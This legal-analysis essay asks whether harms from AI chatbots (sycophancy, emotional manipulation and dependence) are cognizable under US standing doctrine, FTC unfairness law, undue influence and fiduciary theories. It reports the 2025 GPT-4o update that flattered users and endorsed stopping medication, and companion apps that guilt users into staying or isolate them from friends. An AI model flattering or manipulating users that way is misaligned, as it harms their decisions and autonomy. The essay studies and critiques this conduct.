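# Whether sycophancy, manipulation and dependence caused by AI chatbots count as legal harm

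## What makes a harm count in law

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew survey figures in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The cases that newspapers report tend to involve a suicide or a psychotic episode. Losses without physical injury get less attention, such as a bad decision made after too much praise or a friendship that lapsed. A behavioural harm is a loss that reaches the user through changed beliefs, choices, habits or relationships.

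The law acts only on cognizable harm, meaning a loss that a court or regulator will accept as a basis for a claim, a penalty or an order. A person can therefore suffer real behavioural harm and still win nothing in court. Whether behavioural harm from chatbots is cognizable is unsettled, and the answer depends on who brings the case and what they seek.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It comes largely from training, because developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

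Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their weaknesses or emotions rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. Some chatbots, for example, respond to a user's goodbye with simulated distress ("I'll miss you") or a message that makes the user feel guilty for leaving. This can happen without anyone planning it, and JCOTS points out that a design feature can cause harm the developer did not intend.

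Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships, skills or activities. Both conditions are required, so someone who consults a chatbot forty times a day at work but could easily stop is a heavy user but not dependent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version had gone beyond flattery into "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Users had already posted examples, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several, including praise for a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and an endorsement of one user's decision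 to stop taking medication.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the older version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Reward signals are scores that push a model towards some answers and away from others during training. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. The automated tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy.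 It launched the update on the strength of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that sycophantic interactions can "cause distress".

These admissions establish that the product went wrong, and roughly why, but a lawyer would also need to identify someone who lost something. OpenAI mistakenly took the trial users' approval as a sign that the update was fine, and a defendant in a lawsuit could offer the same kind of approval as evidence that nobody was hurt.

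### Ana, Ben and Carla

Three invented users make the legal questions easier to follow. None of them is real, and none of their stories comes from a lawsuit.

Ana describes a weak business idea to a chatbot. The chatbot praises it, and she puts $20,000 of her savings into it.

Ben uses a companion app, a chatbot that its maker markets as a friend or partner. He pays nothing for it. When he says goodbye, the app replies with messages that make him feel guilty, and he stays 15 minutes longer each day than he otherwise would.

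Carla talks to a chatbot for two hours a night and has stopped seeing her friends. She has no diagnosis and says she is happier than before.

### Where the law tests a harm

In the United States, a loss can fail to count as legal harm at three points, and getting past one is little indication that it will get past the others.

A person who wants to sue in a federal court needs standing, the right to have the court hear the claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), standing requires an actual or imminent injury that is concrete and personal to the plaintiff, that the defendant likely caused, and that a court's decision would likely put right. A concrete injury is real rather than abstract, though it may be intangible. Congress cannot waive these requirements because they come from Article III of the Constitution. Article III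 binds only the federal courts, so a person without standing there may still be able to sue in a state court.

A plaintiff who has standing to sue must still prove the particular claim, and most claims have their own injury requirement, such as financial loss, severe emotional distress or damage to reputation. A court can therefore accept an injury as concrete enough for standing but find that it is not the kind the claim requires.

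Regulators apply a separate threshold. The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency) set out its version in a 1980 policy statement on unfair practices, and Congress later wrote the core of it into statute. The agency asks whether a practice causes substantial injury, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it, and whether benefits outweigh the injury. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, and emotional impact ordinarily does not either. But under a footnote in the statement, an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". A private plaintiff cannot count other people's losses toward her own injury.

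The same loss can pass one legal test for harm and fail another, as happened in the case of a man the courts called Buck Doe. He applied for black lung benefits, and the Department of Labor used his Social Security number to identify his claim. It printed the number on hearing notices sent to other claimants, their employers and their lawyers. The government conceded that this broke the Privacy Act, a federal law on how agencies handle personal records. Doe testified that he was "greatly concerned and worried" by the disclosure, but he had no medical bills or lost income from it.

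In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a person in Doe's position "has injury enough to open the courthouse door", meaning that he had standing to sue. He still lost, because the Privacy Act's minimum award of $1,000 went only to people who could prove some "actual damages". The Court assumed, as the lower court had held, that his worry did not qualify. Justice Ginsburg, one of three dissenters, objected that distress is generally the only harm in such cases, so people who could sue would generally recover nothing.

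If a private company had printed its customers' numbers in the same way, the FTC would probably not act over one customer's distress. It could well act over the leak, because its 1980 statement also treats "a significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial, and everyone on the mailing list would face some risk of identity theft. Doe's worry would be enough for standing but not for damages, and the FTC might bring a case without giving that worry much weight.

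### What a court or regulator can order

How much a failed test matters depends on the remedy. Actual damages compensate the plaintiff for a proven loss. *Doe v. Chao* left open whether proven anxiety could qualify under the Privacy Act, although the Court suggested that even a small expense, such as the charge for a Valium prescription, could have been enough. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Court held that actual damages under that Act cover only proven financial loss, so anxiety alone does not qualify. The defendant was the federal government, which can be sued only where Congress has clearly consented, so the Court chose the reading that limited its liability most. That reasoning does not apply to companies, so the same words in a law aimed at them may well cover more.

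Of the three, only Ana has an obvious sum to claim. If her business fails, she can claim up to $20,000, assuming she overcomes the other obstacles to her claim. Ben has spent nothing. Carla would have to put a monetary value on friendships that she does not say she misses.

Statutory damages are a sum that a legislature fixes in advance, so the victim doesn't have to prove the size of the loss. They seem to suit someone like Ben, but whether he could recover them would depend heavily on how the statute is drafted. Doe sought $1,000 in damages of this type and did not get it because he failed to meet a condition in the statute. A legislature can leave that condition out, but a plaintiff in federal court would still need a concrete injury.

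An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Some laws allow injunctions only for particular complaints. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) explains that under the Act, people can get injunctions in suits to see or amend a record, but only money in other suits. An order can be more useful than damages. Early in Doe's case, the government agreed to an order that barred it from printing claimants' numbers on group notices, and the order stood even though none of the claimants collected any money. An order making the app accept Ben's goodbyes would likewise help him more than damages for fifteen minutes of his time, because it would end the problem.

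Civil penalties are sums that a wrongdoer pays to the government as punishment, without a criminal conviction. They do not depend on calculating each victim's losses, and victims do not normally receive them. The FTC can seek them for breaches of the rules it enforces, such as its telemarketing rule (National Law Review, *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations*, 2026). The regulation *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* has capped them at $53,088 per violation under several provisions since January 2025. An unfair practice that breaks no specific rule or earlier order does not bring a penalty the first time.

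A 2026 Virginia bill, SB 796, shows how a legislature might combine these remedies for chatbots. Lawmakers sent it to JCOTS for study instead of passing it. It would have required large chatbot operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. The state's attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Harmed individuals could have sued for an injunction and actual damages, and for punitive damages (extra money to punish the defendant) if the violation was willful or reckless. Carla is more or less the kind of user the bill was meant to protect. The attorney general could have sought penalties without first showing actual damages, but Carla's own suit for money would have had to start with them, and they are the weakest part of her case.

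Whoever sues also has to prove the case. The usual standard in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that each element must be more likely true than not. This is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it generally applies to regulators who bring civil suits as well. It is also all or nothing. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that Ana would have kept her money without the chatbot's praise, she has proved that the praise caused her loss. If the chance is only 40%, she ordinarily recovers nothing, rather than 40% of her $20,000.

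### Why these harms are diffuse

Most behavioural harm from chatbots is diffuse, meaning it is small for each person, spread over many people, partly welcome to those it affects and hard to trace to its cause. This makes it harder for courts to deal with than an injury from a falling crane, which has a clear victim, a date and a hospital bill, and which nobody welcomes.

Ben is the clearest example. Fifteen minutes a day is about 91 hours a year, a real loss but hardly one he would hire a lawyer over. If a million people use the app as he does, they lose 250,000 hours every day. That total doesn't appear in any individual case, and only a body that can look at all the users together has a reason to count it. Ana fits less well because $20,000 is a serious loss for one person, and her difficulty is mostly in tracing the loss to its cause.

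Carla says she is happier, and she may be right. The features that worry researchers are often the ones that users value. JCOTS notes that round-the-clock availability and a constantly supportive tone help some people and cause problems for others. Carla's own account would therefore do little to prove that she was injured. She may still have been harmed, because people can sincerely like something that is bad for them, but a court will want better grounds for rejecting her account than someone else's opinion of how she spends her time.

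Causation is also hard to prove. Businesses fail for many reasons, and Ana might have gone ahead on the word of an enthusiastic brother-in-law. Carla may have drifted away from her friends before she turned to the chatbot. According to JCOTS, most existing studies cannot completely rule out such alternative explanations. The companies hold most of the records that would help. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by former officials of the FTC and the US consumer finance regulator, lists questions that outsiders cannot answer, such as whether a company has compared flattering and unflattering versions of its chatbot to see which keeps more users. Even full access to those records might not establish the cause. OpenAI had all of its own data when it examined its update, but it could offer only an early assessment that several changes, each apparently harmless, may together have made the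 model sycophantic.

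## What the injury would be in sycophancy, manipulation and dependence

Anyone trying to prove that a chatbot caused a loss must first say what the loss is, separately from what the company did wrong, because either can occur without the other. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, for example, has done wrong without injuring anyone. People complaining about chatbots often confuse the two, and offer a vivid example of flattery in place of evidence that somebody lost something.

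### Wrong and loss in each behaviour

The wrong in sycophancy is that the chatbot fits its answer to the user's hopes instead of the facts. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for individual users on chatbots' weaknesses, describes chatbots that admit to mistakes they didn't make when a user challenges them and that copy the user's own errors. An ordinary factual error is different, because a chatbot with the wrong date for a battle will give that date to anyone. Deserved praise isn't sycophantic either.

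One could test Ana's chatbot by submitting her business plan many times, sometimes as her own and sometimes as a competitor's. If the chatbot reliably judged the plan more favorably when it was presented as hers, the plan's merits could not explain the difference. That would be decent evidence of the wrong, but it would not show that she suffered a loss. Ana loses her $20,000 only if the business fails, and she could still make money if the weak idea the chatbot flattered succeeds.

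*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation narrowly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion are both open, but persuasion offers reasons while coercion leaves the person only one reasonable option. The paper treats deception, which works by planting false beliefs, as one kind of manipulation, alongside temptation and guilt that the target doesn't see through. A nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label informs people, while putting the salad at eye level probably influences them without their noticing.

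Ben's case fits this definition badly. The influence is hardly hidden, because he can read the app's guilt-inducing messages, and perhaps nobody at the company intended it. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, but these messages do keep Ben online for 15 minutes a day. Susser and colleagues could answer that the strategy is still hidden if Ben doesn't realise that the messages appear because he is leaving. A broader definition that doesn't require the influence to be hidden avoids this problem. Under either definition, the wrong is the exploitation, and Ben's loss is his time.

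Dependence is a condition of the user, so establishing a wrong also requires showing how the company caused it or what the company did once it knew. Companion-app users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and made affection conditional on the user's investment. Some companions claimed that family or friends would not understand the user. A company whose app does this bears much more responsibility than one whose customers simply enjoy the product.

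Ordinary reliance does not involve this displacement. A blind man who uses a chatbot all day to read his post may struggle without it, but the chatbot adds to what he can do. Addiction is a diagnosis with stricter criteria than dependence. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, includes only one behavioural addiction among its established disorders, gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine signs within a year, and significant impairment or distress. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 also lists gaming disorder. Its signs are impaired control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite bad consequences. This pattern must normally last at least a year and cause significant impairment.

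Neither manual has an entry for chatbot use. Carla has let time with her chatbot replace time with her friends, but she reports no distress, and nobody knows whether she could cut down if she tried. She may be dependent and still fall well short of a diagnosis. There are addiction cases on tobacco, gambling and social media, but a plaintiff in her position would struggle to rely on them.

### Worse off than what?

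The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out one of the best-known accounts of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argued that, in the sense that matters for law, one person harms another by wrongfully setting back their interests. People have an interest in anything they have a stake in, such as their health, money or friendships. A baker who takes a rival's customers by selling better bread sets back the rival's interests but wrongs nobody. Consent also usually removes the wrong, so a boxer who agrees to a fight is not wronged by a fair punch.

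The counterfactual account counts a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not anyone wronged them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this account that compares the actual world with one where the companion does not exist and one where its makers designed it more responsibly. The paper presents most of its claims about particular harms as hypotheses for others to test.

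Both accounts need a baseline, because a setback to an interest has to be measured against something. Ana's loss could be anything from nothing to $20,000, depending on the baseline. Without any chatbot, she might have asked her enthusiastic brother-in-law and lost the $20,000 anyway. A neutral chatbot might have pointed out the flaws in the plan and saved her the money. A friend might have done the same, but plenty of friends would have encouraged her.

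The responsible-design baseline works well for Ben. An app that accepted his goodbyes would give him the same company and save him the 15 minutes. If the baseline is having no app at all, he may have no complaint, because he would lose whatever comfort he gets from it.

Carla's injury is harder to identify. Without the chatbot she might be out with friends, or at home watching television. If the chatbot had encouraged her to ring her friends, she might have kept both it and them. A human friend would have bad evenings, ask for favours and probably want to meet her other friends, but few people would think a software company owes her that kind of friendship.

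Courts that hear negligence claims usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, which here means providing a better-designed chatbot. This baseline is sensible, but it depends again on Feinberg's idea of a wrong, because nobody can describe the proper chatbot without first deciding what the company owed its users. If the baseline is a brilliant financial adviser, every mediocre answer counts as a harm. Knox and colleagues try to avoid this result by not counting a failure to benefit someone as a harm. A company could use the same point against Ana, arguing that the chatbot's praise was a mediocre free opinion she was welcome to ignore. Her best reply is that the chatbot did more than fail to help, because it gave her a new reason to invest.

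### Manipulation as a harm in itself

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful in itself. If they are right, Ben does not have to put a price on fifteen minutes.

1. People have an interest in autonomy, which means thinking through their options and acting for reasons they recognise as their own.
2. Manipulation changes a decision by exploiting a weakness without the person noticing.
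3. Nobody can weigh, accept or reject an influence that they do not notice.
4. A manipulated person therefore acts for reasons that are not fully their own, and sometimes towards ends they did not choose.
5. This damages their autonomy even if the decision turns out well.

Susser and colleagues accept that even well-meant manipulation is harmful. Someone who secretly steers a friend into eating better and exercising makes him healthier, but the friend no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues think a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify the harm, so manipulation isn't always wrong. Financial losses also matter on their view, but as a result of the damage to autonomy. The privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove likewise list lost autonomy among privacy harms.

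Ryan Calo, a law professor, had described the commercial version in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Salespeople have always exploited weaknesses that most people share, but Calo worried, in a passage Susser and colleagues quote, that firms would come to "exploit the limits of each individual consumer's ability" to pursue his or her own interests. In 2014 a firm had to infer those limits from clicks and purchases, whereas Ben may have told his companion app directly that he is lonely.

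The third premise is weak in Ben's case, because he does notice the messages. Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) fits his case better. Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, whether or not the person notices it. He objects to manipulation partly for reasons of autonomy and dignity, and partly because people usually know their own interests better than a manipulator does, and the manipulator usually has other interests in mind. This second argument is about welfare, so it fails where the manipulator is well informed and means well. That exception may not cover a chatbot company, because the company gains from longer sessions.

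A sceptic can still reject the fifth premise. On a purely welfare-based view, autonomy matters because it generally helps people get what is good for them, so a manipulated choice that turns out well does the person no harm. Philosophers have not settled whether this view is right. A court would probably find it easier to side with the sceptic, if only because damages are hard to calculate for a harm that leaves the victim better off.

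### Objections

Manipulation may be too vague a concept for the law to use. Sunstein concedes much of this, because manipulation takes so many forms that a society with free markets and free speech finds it very hard to regulate as such. But he thinks the case for regulating it grows stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and the manipulation bypasses people's judgement more effectively. A legislature can also avoid the general concept by banning particular conduct, such as trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. This seems a good answer for Ben's app, but it helps less with sycophancy, because "great idea" is sometimes an accurate reply.

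Another objection is that the autonomy argument is paternalistic. Carla says she is happier, and it is not obvious what entitles a judge to disagree. Defenders of the argument can reply that a rule against manipulation restrains the company and leaves Carla free to talk to the chatbot as much as she likes. But that reply fails if nobody manipulated her and she drifted into two hours a night because she enjoyed the chatbot's company.

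Sycophancy is also hard to call an injury because people like it. OpenAI's trial users approved of the flattering GPT-4o, and a law that treats flattery as an injury seems to overrule them. But a preference counts for more when people know what they are choosing. Ana presumably valued the praise because she took it for an honest opinion, and she might not value it at all if she learned that the chatbot praised nearly every plan. People can also have desires they would rather not have. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but hopes to quit. Similarly, a user can enjoy flattery while wishing for a straight answer.

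*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research showing that systems built to maximise engagement have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A company that relies on its users' approval might therefore be relying partly on preferences that its own system has shaped.

These replies don't apply to everyone. Someone who asks a chatbot for praise, knowing that the praise is worthless as advice, gets what they asked for, and on Feinberg's account their consent removes the wrong. So the objection is strong for informed users but weak for people like Ana. How many users belong to each group is an empirical question.

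### Undue influence

Courts have handled cases of exploited weakness and dependence for centuries without resolving the philosophical questions they raise. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a person can have a transaction set aside if someone obtained their consent by improper pressure or by abusing a relationship of trust.

Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, resigned in June 1964, a day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him that he had no time to consult a lawyer and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned immediately. The criminal charges were dismissed a month later, but the district refused to take him back.

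In the California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges found no duress or fraud in these allegations, but they let him pursue a claim of undue influence. They did not decide whether his account was true. They looked for two things, a person with a weakened ability to resist and excessive pressure from the other side. Their opinion lists seven common signs of such pressure:

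- discussing the deal at an unusual time
- closing it in an unusual place
- demanding that the person finish at once
- dwelling on the dangers of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of advisers on the weaker side
- claiming that there is no time to consult any

Ana's conversation shows hardly any of these. The judges warned that the doctrine doesn't release people from ordinary bad bargains, such as buying desert land because the seller promises another Palm Springs, and Ana's case looks much like that one. Ben has a slightly stronger claim, because his app does emphasize the consequences of leaving and he has no adviser.

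English law also covers less overt influence. The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) dealt with wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a claimant must prove that she placed trust in the other party, or came under their ascendancy, and that the relationship does not readily explain the transaction. The burden of producing evidence then shifts to the other side, and the court may infer undue influence unless they offer a satisfactory explanation. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the court takes for granted that one party had influence over the other. The transaction must still call for an explanation, because otherwise every child's birthday present to a parent would be suspect.

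Lord Nicholls also confirmed that the claimant need not show that the transaction left her worse off, although such cases seldom arise over harmless deals. She can win because of how the other party obtained her consent, which is about as close as existing law comes to the fifth premise of the autonomy argument.

The usual remedy is to set the transaction aside, so that each party gives back what it received. That suits a mortgage or a large gift but does little for the three users. Ana has no deal with the chatbot company worth undoing, since her money went to suppliers and a landlord. Courts sometimes undo a deal because of a third person's influence, as the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) shows. Catherine Waller-Edwards had signed a £384,000 joint mortgage under her partner's undue influence. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan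 would pay off his own debts, and the justices held that this knowledge should have put the bank on inquiry. Ana's landlord would have no similar reason to suspect that a chatbot had talked her into the lease.

Ben has no transaction to set aside, and no court can give him back his evenings. Carla could perhaps show trust and ascendancy, if a court accepted that a company can acquire them through software. An ordinary monthly subscription, like a birthday present, would not call for explanation, but a very large purchase might. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a widely covered case in which a wife discovered that her husband had paid $10,000 inside an app for a virtual girlfriend. If Carla had done the same, the company would have to explain the transaction.

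### Duties of loyalty

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, to act in another person's interests. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), proposed extending such duties to online companies that hold sensitive information about their users. These companies could not use that information against a user's interests, even if their terms of service made no such promise. Balkin suggested matching the duties to the kind of dependence a service encourages, so that not every website would be treated like a doctor. His later restatement, whose abstract appears in *Fiduciaries* (2020), names the duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty.

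Balkin's proposal concerns personal data, so it covers Ben's app if the app uses what he confided to make its guilt trips more effective. It fits Ana's case poorly because her complaint is about bad advice. Under Lange's wider version, a developer that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user has undertaken to act in the user's interest, and owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. Training a model on satisfaction scores can itself create a conflict of loyalty, so Lange's theory might well cover the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update without anyone having to identify a user who was harmed.

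Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) and in a short introduction to it, *Symposium*. Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that because Facebook earns its money from advertisers, what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Facebook also provides a communications network, whereas doctors and lawyers provide expert judgement about an individual. Most users did not know that Facebook classified their interests, so it is hard to say they accepted a fiduciary relationship. Khan and Pozen feared that talk of loyalty would distract from the company's business model and market power. In his restatement, Balkin replies that the duties are compatible with those owed to shareholders, that they would change business models, and that competition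 law should be used alongside them.

The point about expertise is much weaker against chatbots, because Ana asked for a judgement on her own plan and had to disclose the plan to get one. The conflict with shareholders applies almost unchanged, since a company that profits from attention does better when Ben stays. That conflict would get worse if companies began inserting advertisements into conversations with companion chatbots. Figueroa wants the law to prohibit such advertisements when they are undisclosed, and expects the loss from each one to look trivial and the total to be large.

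Under fiduciary law, a court can make a disloyal fiduciary give up the profit from the disloyalty, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. In Ben's case, that profit might be a few cents a day. To recover it, he would also need new law or a judge willing to extend the existing law, because no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law when the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* appeared.

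It is unclear what a duty of loyalty would require in Carla's case. Hartzog (2023), in written answers to the US Senate, argued that lawmakers should demand more loyalty the more exposed people are to language models, so Carla would be among those owed the most. But loyalty could mean giving her the conversation she wants tonight or encouraging her to see her friends. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) argues more generally that nobody can judge whether such a duty is a good idea without knowing what it would require.

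A legislature could impose liability without requiring a fiduciary relationship. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law, would make a chatbot provider liable for "any injury" its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The bill defines eighteen terms but not "injury", so Ben and Carla would still have to persuade a court that the word includes lost evenings and lapsed friendships.

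## Concrete injury and the right to sue

If Congress passed a law that gave Ben $1,000 for his lost evenings, he might still be unable to claim the money in federal court, because federal judges decide for themselves whether a plaintiff has a real injury.

The modern test for standing comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Conservationists objected to a rule that freed US agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad would threaten endangered species. Two of them swore they had travelled to see such animals and meant to go back, but they had no definite plans. The Court held that the conservationists lacked standing. Justice Scalia's opinion set out three requirements: injury, causation and redress. The harm must not result merely from the independent choices of someone outside the case, and it must be likely, not just possible, that a court's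 decision would help.

The wildlife law allowed "any person" to sue over a breach, but Scalia held that a plaintiff still needed an injury. General allegations of injury may be enough at the start of a case, but the plaintiff needs evidence later.

Causation is easier to show at this stage than at trial, so the influence of Ana's enthusiastic brother-in-law would matter mostly later. She would still need to give details linking her harm to the chatbot. Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026) describes a Maryland case in which six of 17 named plaintiffs alleged specific harms after a cyberattack. The judge dismissed the suit, partly because none of the six had tied those harms closely enough to the attack.

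### Future harm and harmless errors

A harm that has not happened yet rarely gives someone the right to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and this one depended on a chain of five events, starting with a decision to target those contacts. The groups had also taken expensive steps to keep their conversations private, but the Court disregarded the expense because people cannot give themselves standing by spending money on a hypothetical danger. A chatbot user who pays for blocking software because she fears becoming dependent would have much the same problem.

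In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a harm that had happened but was hard to see. Spokeo ran a search engine for information about people. According to Thomas Robins, its profile of him wrongly said that he was married, had children, was in his fifties, had a job, was fairly affluent and held a graduate degree. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows a person to recover either actual damages or $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation.

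An appeals court let Robins proceed because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own rights and not just other people's. The Supreme Court sent the case back because that reasoning showed the injury was personal but did not establish that it was concrete. Justice Alito wrote that judges should consider both history and the views of Congress when deciding whether an intangible injury is concrete. A technical breach may hurt nobody, and he gave a wrong zip code as an example. The appeals court later decided that the errors about Robins were serious enough to count as a concrete injury.

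### Ramirez and the 8,184 others

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car in her own name. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only his first and last names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals.

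Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, whose files carried the same kind of alert. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 had standing to bring the main claim, that TransUnion had been careless about accuracy.

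TransUnion had sent reports about those 1,853 people to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. Justice Kavanaugh compared their injury to defamation, which involves telling a third party something that exposes the victim to contempt. Although the alerts read only "potential match", he thought the harm was close enough to defamation.

The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the two sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor in that period. Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. They replied that they had still been exposed to a risk of harm. He compared this to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which gives her no reason to sue. An imminent risk can justify an injunction, but it justifies damages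 only if the risk itself causes some separate harm. Many of the 6,332 would not have known about their alleged injury until they received a damages cheque.

The same distinction would apply to people who used ChatGPT during the GPT-4o update. Ana received the flattery and acted on it, while someone who asked only for a lasagne recipe risked getting bad advice but came to no harm. He could not recover damages in a federal court, however poorly OpenAI had tested the model.

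### Old equivalents for new harms

Physical injury and lost money automatically count as concrete. For most other harms, *TransUnion* requires a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. The match need not be exact, but Kavanaugh warned judges not to loosen the rule to suit "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about which cases courts should hear.

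Fraud is the obvious comparison for sycophancy. A fraudster knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement, and the victim relies on it and loses something. Ana fits this well because she relied on the flattery and lost money, though she hardly needs the comparison, since lost money is a concrete injury anyway. The comparison fails for users who never acted on the flattery. In *Trichell v. Midland Credit Management* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, denied standing to two people who had received allegedly misleading debt letters but had not been deceived by them. The court reasoned that fraud had always required reliance and damage, and that the two had shown neither.

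The best comparison for Ben may be intrusion upon seclusion, the privacy tort of prying into or disturbing someone's private life in a highly offensive way. It doesn't require financial loss, and appeals courts have applied it to unwanted messages. In *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services* (2020), Amy Coney Barrett, then an appeals judge in Chicago, accepted a handful of unwanted texts as a concrete injury. The Eleventh Circuit once considered a single text too trivial, but reversed itself in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), holding that the harm must resemble the traditional one in kind but need not match it in degree. That helps Ben, because fifteen minutes is a small harm.

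Ben opened the app himself, and a person who invites a conversation can't easily call it an intrusion. Companies also rely on consent in their terms of service. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that a ChatGPT user had agreed to the disclosure she was suing over. Ben would have a better case if the app sent "I miss you" notifications at midnight after he had closed it and turned notifications off. Even then, some judges read the tort strictly. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, denied standing to a woman whose clicks and mouse movements a pet-supply website had recorded, because the recording did not resemble a highly offensive intrusion.

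Whether distress counts as a concrete injury is less settled. In a footnote to *TransUnion*, the Court declined to decide whether distress about a future risk could qualify by comparison with intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that requires outrageous conduct and severe suffering. Appeals courts have disagreed about anxiety. In *Wadsworth v. Kross, Lieberman & Stone* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that a debtor's anxiety and embarrassment were not enough. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), where hackers had published an employee's records, the Third Circuit held that distress can count when it comes from a substantial risk of a concrete harm.

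A user who suffers a breakdown after months of chatbot conversations has a much stronger claim to concrete injury than either of those plaintiffs. Ben could argue from *Drazen* that his twinge of guilt differs from severe distress only in degree, but a judge might well answer that the law has never treated ordinary guilt as an injury.

Undue influence is the closest match for what people find troubling about companion apps, since it deals with abused trust and does not require a financial loss. However, much of the helpful authority is English, and while *Spokeo* referred to "English or American courts", *TransUnion* mentioned only American ones. *Odorizzi*, the Californian case about the schoolteacher, partly addresses this problem. A larger problem is that courts use undue influence to undo transactions, so the comparison would be weakest for users who have paid the company nothing. They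 have no transaction to undo, and they need the comparison most because, unlike paying users, they cannot point to lost money.

### Wasted time and overpayment

Ben could also argue that his lost time counts as an injury. In *Dieffenbach v. Barnes & Noble* (2018), thieves had tampered with the card readers in the company's bookshops, and the Seventh Circuit accepted the hours customers spent dealing with their banks as a real loss. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit took a similar view of time spent responding to a data breach.

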